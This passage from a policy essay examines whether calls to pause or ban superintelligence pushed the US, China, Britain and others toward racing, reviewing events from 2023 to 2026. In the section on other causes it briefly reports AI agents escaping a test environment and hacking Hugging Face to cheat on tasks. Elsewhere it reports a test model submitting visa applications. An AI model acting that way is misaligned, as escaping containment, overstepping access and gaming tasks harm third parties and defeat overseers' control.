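If a signal this strong did not send Beijing racing toward superintelligence, a petition that also warns of disaster seems unlikely to. But the controls also took away many of the chips such a race would need, so Beijing may have wanted to race and been unable to. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the shortage of computing power as a real constraint on Chinese laboratories, though one they have found ways around.

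### Whether Beijing had superintelligence in view

China's 2017 AI plan was mostly about industry. It aimed for the core AI sector to produce 150 billion yuan a year by 2020 and 1 trillion by 2030, and for AI to be used in factories, hospitals, farms, courts and the armed forces. It also warned about job losses and risks to privacy, and promised AI that was "safe, reliable, and controllable".

Analysts disagree about how much changed after ChatGPT. In The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), published a month before the Statement, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and that its leaders had not made it a national target. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues instead that the party-state had come to see general intelligence as attainable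 and necessary. Part of its evidence is Wu's prediction about superintelligence, but Wu heads Alibaba and does not speak for the Politburo. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that China funds several routes to AGI, including brain-inspired systems and robots that learn from the physical world. A search for one large American-style project could therefore miss some of the effort.

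China's 2026 five-year plan supports the sceptics' view. It calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", which *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes as deliberately cautious, and most of its AI content concerns putting existing kinds of AI to work. The Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", which does not imply a machine that matches people at everything. The plan came out five months after the Statement, so it is not strictly evidence of earlier beliefs, but much of its wording repeats an August 2025 policy almost verbatim. Military interest in AI did not depend on superintelligence either. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare with AI and unmanned systems.

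The evidence from later in 2026 is more mixed. VandeHei (2026) reported in *Inside China's mind on AI* that officials were still focused on widespread domestic use that they could monitor and steer. In November, however, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post that discusses the article, gives the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If the party's leaders are only now starting to think about superintelligence, they were among those who could have learned most from a call for a ban in 2025, although *Qiushi*, at least, presented the idea as a danger.

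Official use of the word "superintelligence" has also become a poor guide to state interest in it. In September 2026 the Trump administration began to say "super intelligence" where it had said "artificial intelligence", and China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the U.S. formulation", according to *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The two countries then agreed on a "super intelligence" dialogue that is about AI in general (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump's remark that month about winning superintelligence may also have been about AI in general. Counting mentions of the word before and after the ban campaign will therefore show a large rise that is unrelated to the campaign.

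### Middle powers

Most rich countries had decided years earlier that AI mattered. Canada announced a national strategy in March 2017, a few months before China did, and France followed in 2018. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, a translated lecture for senior Chinese officials, lists Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Russia among the countries with their own strategies. These strategies mainly cover research, skills, start-ups and public services.

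Britain is the clearest exception. In its 2021 AI strategy, the government said it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, and in 2023 it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. British officials had therefore encountered the idea, mostly as a danger, well before ControlAI sent them a draft bill.

There is little evidence either way for the other middle powers. Poorer countries seem to want access to ordinary AI. In July 2026, 29 states signed up to a Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation that, according to Asia Society, offers infrastructure and help with building capacity. A government short of data centres and engineers could learn from a call for a ban that superintelligence would be decisive, but still be unable to act on this. The countries to watch are those with money, access to chips and no settled view, perhaps including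 some of the Gulf states, Japan and South Korea.

### Was the secret already out?

Some supporters of a ban argue that states recognised the strategic value of advanced AI long before the campaign for a ban began. They can point to AlphaGo, the chip controls, the Action Plan and trillions of dollars of investment. By 2025 any competent defence ministry knew that AI mattered, with or without a petition, and the American commission had already proposed a crash programme to build something very like superintelligence.

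The argument is convincing about AI in general, but the worry about calls for a ban is that they will persuade states that superintelligence would be decisive. An official might be 95% sure that AI will matter to national power but put only a 10% chance on superintelligence being decisive, so calls for a ban could raise the second estimate far more than the first. Someone who believes only that AI matters will buy drones, data centres and training courses. Only someone who believes superintelligence would be decisive has a reason to concentrate spending on a single project and rush it through safety tests.

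A government can believe that AI is useful to its armed forces without believing that superintelligence has strategic value. Lindsay expects AI to have a long and complicated future in armed forces, but doubts that it can take over the judgement on which wars depend. An official who agreed with him would fund military AI and turn down a superintelligence programme. To show that calling for a ban would not alert governments to superintelligence's strategic value, supporters of a ban would need evidence that governments already believed in it. They have some evidence for the United States, disputed evidence for China and almost none for most other countries.

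If Altman's predictions and several trillion dollars could not convince a government that superintelligence would be decisive, an open letter calling for a ban seems unlikely to do so. This weakens the worry that such calls advertise superintelligence's strategic value. But officials could dismiss Altman because he has a commercial interest in AI, and it is harder to dismiss a Nobel laureate who wants superintelligence banned.

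## How governments responded to calls for a pause or ban, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, governments that had disregarded company forecasts about superintelligence began to hear from people who wanted the work stopped. If such calls advertise the technology, the effect should appear in what those governments did next, and their budgets would be the best evidence of it.

Calls for a ban are a stronger test of whether prohibition advertises superintelligence's strategic value than calls to pause or slow AI development, so the table lists the two separately. It also separates funded programmes from presidents' remarks, because a funded programme is stronger evidence.

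| Date of the call | Kind of call | What governments did soon afterwards | New money or programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023: open letter on systems beyond GPT-4 | Pause | Britain funded an AI taskforce | £100 million, for a taskforce that Britain had announced before the letter |
| 22 October 2025: *Statement on Superintelligence* | Ban | Trump launched the Genesis Mission | A programme on AI for science |
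| 3 September 2026: Sanders and Casar announce their bill | Ban | Trump spoke of winning superintelligence | None announced |
| 12 September 2026: essay by Anthropic's chief executive | Slowdown | Trump renamed AI and set up a task force; China's ministries rejected the essay | None announced |

Only the first two calls came shortly before new money or a new programme, so they could most easily show extra effort.

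### Britain after the pause letter

On 13 March 2023, in a review of its defence and foreign policy, the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter nine days later. On 24 April the government gave the taskforce £100 million. Ministers wanted it to build "sovereign" national capability and make the systems safe and reliable.

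The government already had its plan when scientists published the letter asking for a halt, and it announced £100 million a month later. The letter may have hurried the announcement or raised the sum, but nobody has shown that it did.

The taskforce then moved away from building AI. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth had recently published an essay urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". His team concentrated on safety research, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models built by others. The ministry kept the work on national capability. Britain had begun with both aims, but it put more weight on safety after a spring and summer of warnings. The balance link in the earlier chain seems to have failed here, because officials took in the danger at least as much as the value.

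Britain, however, had less to gain from racing than the United States or China. It could not have outspent the American companies, and testing their models gave it influence at little expense.

The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023, and in October it ordered developers to report the training of very large models. Nobody in Washington started a crash programme. In May 2024 a group of senators asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research, but Congress never provided the money. The senators took the figure from a national security commission that had reported in 2021, before the letter, so their request was probably not a delayed response to it.

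China's Politburo briefly mentioned AGI on 28 April 2023, five weeks after the letter. It was much more likely responding to ChatGPT than to the letter, since Chinese companies were already rushing to copy ChatGPT.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission thirty-three days after the Future of Life Institute published the Statement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI, with the energy secretary in charge of combining the national laboratories' scientists, supercomputers and data into one research system. The order describes the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Both the timing and this comparison closely fit the worry that calls for a ban advertise superintelligence's strategic value to states.

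The rest of the order fits much less well. Its text, in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, does not mention superintelligence, AGI or any campaign against them. It lists fields such as biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. CIO Dive reported that the order refers to the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and that plan's "need to invest in AI-enabled science". It also named higher productivity and energy dominance as goals.

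Much of the programme also existed before the Statement. Congress had given the Energy Department $150 million in July 2025 for AI models built on the department's scientific data. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had been calling AI a second Manhattan Project since early that year, and the congressional commission had used the same comparison in 2024. The order provided no money and required officials to work within the funds Congress appropriated.

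The timing is not very surprising either, and needs no special explanation. Besides the Genesis Mission, the administration issued at least four major AI orders or plans between 23 January 2025 and 2 June 2026, some of which appear in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). If such announcements came at random at that rate, about 23% of 33-day periods would contain at least one.

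The order does not mention the Statement, but this is only moderate evidence that the Statement had no influence. An official who had learned from it that superintelligence would be decisive would not want to remind readers of its warning by citing it. The earlier funding and the choice of scientific fields are better evidence. The Genesis Mission may one day train very powerful general models, but in November 2025 it was a plan to use AI in laboratories.

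Later orders show no sudden change in how the administration valued AI. The White House's December 2025 *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* says American leadership in AI will promote security and "dominance across many domains". The AI Action Plan had used the word "dominance" five months earlier, before the Statement.

By June 2026 the administration had added some oversight. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says that advanced AI makes the country stronger but raises new security problems that agencies must handle together. Under the resulting voluntary scheme, described in heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which new systems count as frontier models. The government was therefore already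 examining the most capable systems three months before the September calls.

### Trump's replies in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their best models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within a day. Amodei did not ask for a ban on superintelligence.

A reporter put the idea to Trump on 13 September at his golf resort in Ireland. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that some guardrails were possible but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising things that "won't happen".

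Nine days later, on the day of his speech to the UN General Assembly, he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". This looks like the Irish version with "superintelligence" as the new noun, a word he proposed in the UN speech as a new name for AI. There is no sign that he changed his estimate of the technology between the two remarks, so what looked like a possible advertising effect of the Sanders bill may only be a change in vocabulary.

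Trump's answer in Ireland also fits the case in the earlier table where a government is sure its rival will build anyway and does not believe the warning. He was already saying that AI was valuable, so he did not need to learn it from Amodei's essay, and he showed no public sign that the essay frightened him.

Other Republicans responded similarly. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", and proposed one big meeting with the industry. Two days later he ruled out a moratorium, saying it would give China the advantage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that laboratories should be accountable for what they made but that the country had to stay ahead.

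The call may still have made restraint harder, even if it did not make anyone value superintelligence more. It led the president and the speaker to reject a slowdown publicly, and a leader who has done that will find it more embarrassing to accept one later, as Reagan might have after Reykjavik. The size of this effect is hard to judge, because Trump reverses himself more easily than most leaders, and by early October he had set up a body to study the risks he had dismissed.

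### A new name, an accord and a task force

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The new term covers exactly what American law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a proper definition to Congress. Trump had complained at the UN that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then polled users of his social network, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

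Calls for restraint may have helped to prompt Trump's order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's view that Trump wanted to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". If so, criticism of AI led the government to advertise it under a more appealing name, though to American voters rather than to other states.

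The new name could also mislead foreign governments. If they read that Washington has a "Super Intelligence Force", they might conclude that it has started a programme to build superintelligence. China's foreign ministry seems to have understood that only the wording had changed, but a smaller ministry with fewer people following American politics might not. In the United States, officials may now take campaigners' demand to ban superintelligence as a demand to ban every chatbot.

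The same day, the leaders of five AI companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page safety accord with Trump. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord has no penalties or timeline, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

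Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes him as saying that it will "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence"; it is also meant to protect Americans' interests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

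The Force could be the beginning of a state programme, since an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official lead it. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) quotes Clayton as saying that "the risk of not being first is high" and that no American should think a coordinated slowdown is a good strategy. The Force's charter also warns against overregulation.

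But the Force had no budget and no statutory authority when it started, and its early work was oversight. It held its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it asked the president's science advisers for a study of three subjects:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other research with both peaceful and harmful uses
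- "model control and accountability"

Michael was to build a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and hacks. The Force's leaders had told companies that week not to delay such reports, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Participants in the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory body, so it may end up doing much of the oversight itself (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

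These events partly test Landau-Taylor's prediction that a government convinced of AI's importance and danger would take it from private companies and give it to the military. A year after the Statement, the Trump administration was leaving development with the companies and asking them to police themselves. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because Trump was convinced of AI's importance but not its danger. If the Force's report persuades him of the danger too, Landau-Taylor's conditions will be closer to being met, and Clayton and Michael would be well placed to take over.

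It is also too early to expect much funding. The 120 days end on 12 February 2027, and the administration's next regular budget request is due that month. A programme inspired by the September calls would probably appear first in that request, unless the Pentagon paid for it from existing funds or kept it secret.

### Beijing's reply

China's government responded to Amodei's essay within two days. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in ...". The ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as though it were American policy, much as Patell and Guest's research on Chinese military writers would suggest.

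Beijing could easily read Amodei's essay as an attempt to contain China, because he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. China might have reacted differently to a call for a slowdown without those demands, so its reaction is poor evidence of how it would respond to a worldwide ban that bound both countries equally.

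The state-run newspaper Global Times published several Chinese comments that come close to inferring from calls for a pause that superintelligence is strategically valuable. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who said that no company will really slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, said that American companies and politicians saw AI competition as the key to whether American hegemony could continue. In the model described earlier, a government had the strongest reason to build if it thought a rival's call for a pause was a ruse.

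Stan quotes Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, who said that once people describe AI as a technology that settles national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". This comes even closer to the objection to ban calls, which is that strong language about what AI could do leads officials to see its makers as assets of the state.

None of these commentators plans Chinese programmes, though, and a state newspaper chose them to criticise an American company. They drew their conclusions from a mix of a slowdown essay, chip policy and politicians' remarks. Qi's article appeared 13 days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill and does not mention it. None of the commentators said that China should therefore build superintelligence. Their stated conclusion was that countries should cooperate, and the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo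 Jiakun, likewise condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

China's minister of state security published an essay that weekend on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). It was probably not a reply to Amodei's essay, since he must have written most of it before Amodei's came out. Fear for the regime is different from fear that nobody can control a superintelligence, and it may lead Beijing to supervise AI companies closely while still wanting them to win.

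Beijing's hostility did not last long in practice. Xi visited Washington later that month, and Trump announced "joint guardrails" after the meeting. Alongside the "super intelligence" dialogue, the two countries agreed to a channel for discussing incidents. A government that saw all talk of restraint as a trick and had decided to race would have had little use for such a channel, though China may have agreed to it to get better terms on trade or a say in American rules.

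The November article in *Qiushi* on the threat of an intelligence explosion matters more than another comment in the Global Times, because officials read the journal to learn what the leadership wants them to think. The article suggests that the party has recognised the danger of superintelligence as well as its power, which is better than recognising only the power. But it is only one publication, and the Soviet biological weapons programme showed that a government's public position can reveal little about its secret work.

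The talks could also lead either country to want a bargaining chip, as Kissinger did with the cruise missile. Neither has announced a larger programme for that purpose, and the guardrails do not yet limit anything large enough to trade.

### The declarations at the United Nations

On 21 September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that a UN scientific panel warned the same day that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Over the next two days, the secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for the "responsible pacing" of AI, the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls, and Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. By 28 September, a group of heads of state had issued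 *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.

The declaration called for control of superintelligence, not a ban, despite the title of Aguirre's statement. Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute and had a strong incentive to present the week as a success for his campaign. His own demands went further and included a halt to AI systems that improve themselves.

The declaration is useful mainly because Norway and Finland led it. Norway is one of the countries to watch for an advertising effect, because it has one of the world's largest investment funds and can buy American chips. After a year of calls for a ban, its government chose to talk about control. Finland had left the mine treaty only months before because it feared Russia, so it does not always put restraint ahead of military security.

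A government can easily sign a public declaration while funding a superintelligence programme. It is also hard to tell how the calls affected the governments that signed, because there is no similar group of countries that did not hear them. But if the main thing governments had learned from the campaign was that superintelligence would be worth having, 22 of them would probably not have responded by signing this declaration.

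Britain would be an even better test, because campaigners have reached more legislators there than almost anywhere else. The government refused to back Sobel's ban. It had promised up to £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit, but it did so in June 2025, four months before the Statement and over a year before the bill.

### Other causes at work in September 2026

Several other factors were also influencing governments in the same weeks as the calls. Each would lead a government to act slightly differently, so their effects can be partly distinguished.

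AI incidents best explain the Force's agenda. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their tasks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* lists this first among the causes of the new alarm, along with an Anthropic report on users who had sought help with biological weapons. At its first meeting, the Force asked about hacking, biology and control over models, and wanted companies to report incidents quickly, as a government worried about these events would. If a call for a ban had convinced officials that superintelligence was valuable, they would more likely have asked about chips, electricity and how to build it before anyone else.

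The incidents also helped prompt the calls, so many government actions that look like responses to the calls may be responses to the incidents.

The November midterm elections explain the new name and the speed. AI had become an issue, with voters in both parties angry about data centres that used farmland and water and raised electricity bills. Barack Obama had just advised Democrats to campaign on AI safety. A president in that position would want to look active without hurting the industry, and a new name, an unenforceable accord and a task force without a budget would all help him do that.

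Companies had their own reasons to influence the response. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations compares the two companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, since neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will too. Lobbying would tend to produce self-regulation, which the accord provided, and tighter limits on Chinese competitors, which Amodei had asked for. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's first AI czar, was also due to advise the Force from outside.

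Trade and diplomacy with China explain much of the language about winning. Xi's visit was already scheduled when Trump spoke in Ireland, and a president about to negotiate with a rival rarely suggests he might slow down. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. The visit can therefore explain both Trump's earlier boasts and the guardrails that followed.

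New capabilities are the hardest cause to separate, because they affect everything else. By September, AI researchers were openly discussing systems that would build their own successors. A defence ministry could see without a petition that the technology had become more powerful. If a large state programme appears in 2027, better models will be an obvious explanation, as they would have been if nobody had proposed a ban.

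### Which links the record can test

There is good evidence that calls for a pause or ban reach senior levels of government. The American president answered Amodei's call for a slowdown within a day, and two Chinese ministries answered within two days. Calls for a ban have reached nearly as high a level in Britain, where the prime minister's office replied to legislators who supported one. In the United States and China, the leaders' public answers were about slowing down, so it is less certain that top leaders there have seriously considered a ban.

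There is much less evidence about whether beliefs changed. Trump used the same sentence before and after he adopted the campaigners' word. The Chinese commentators believed that Americans regarded AI as decisive, but they may have believed that for years, and several of their reasons had nothing to do with calls for restraint. Nobody has published a before-and-after assessment from inside either government. A small rise in belief, such as the nine points in the earlier example, would not be detectable from speeches.

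Governments weighed the value and danger of superintelligence differently. Britain in 2023 and the 22 countries in 2026 put control first. Trump put winning first and dismissed the danger, at least until the Force began to study it. China's government put some emphasis on both control and winning. The United States and China had the best chance of building superintelligence and were the least willing to change their plans in response to the warning, which is worrying for campaigners. But they were also the most committed to AI before any of the calls, so little of their unwillingness can be blamed on the calls.

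The record so far is evidence against the worry that calls for a pause or ban lead governments to put more effort into superintelligence, though the evidence is stronger for 2023 than for 2026. The pause letter is more than three years old, and no government is known to have started a programme because of it. The Statement is just over a year old, and the one large American programme that followed it had earlier roots and a different purpose. The calls of September 2026 are less than three months old, which is too soon for most government budgets to reflect them. A secret programme is possible, although training frontier models requires enormous data centres that are visible to satellites. A government could rent capacity from companies instead of building its own, and outsiders might then not notice for a long time.
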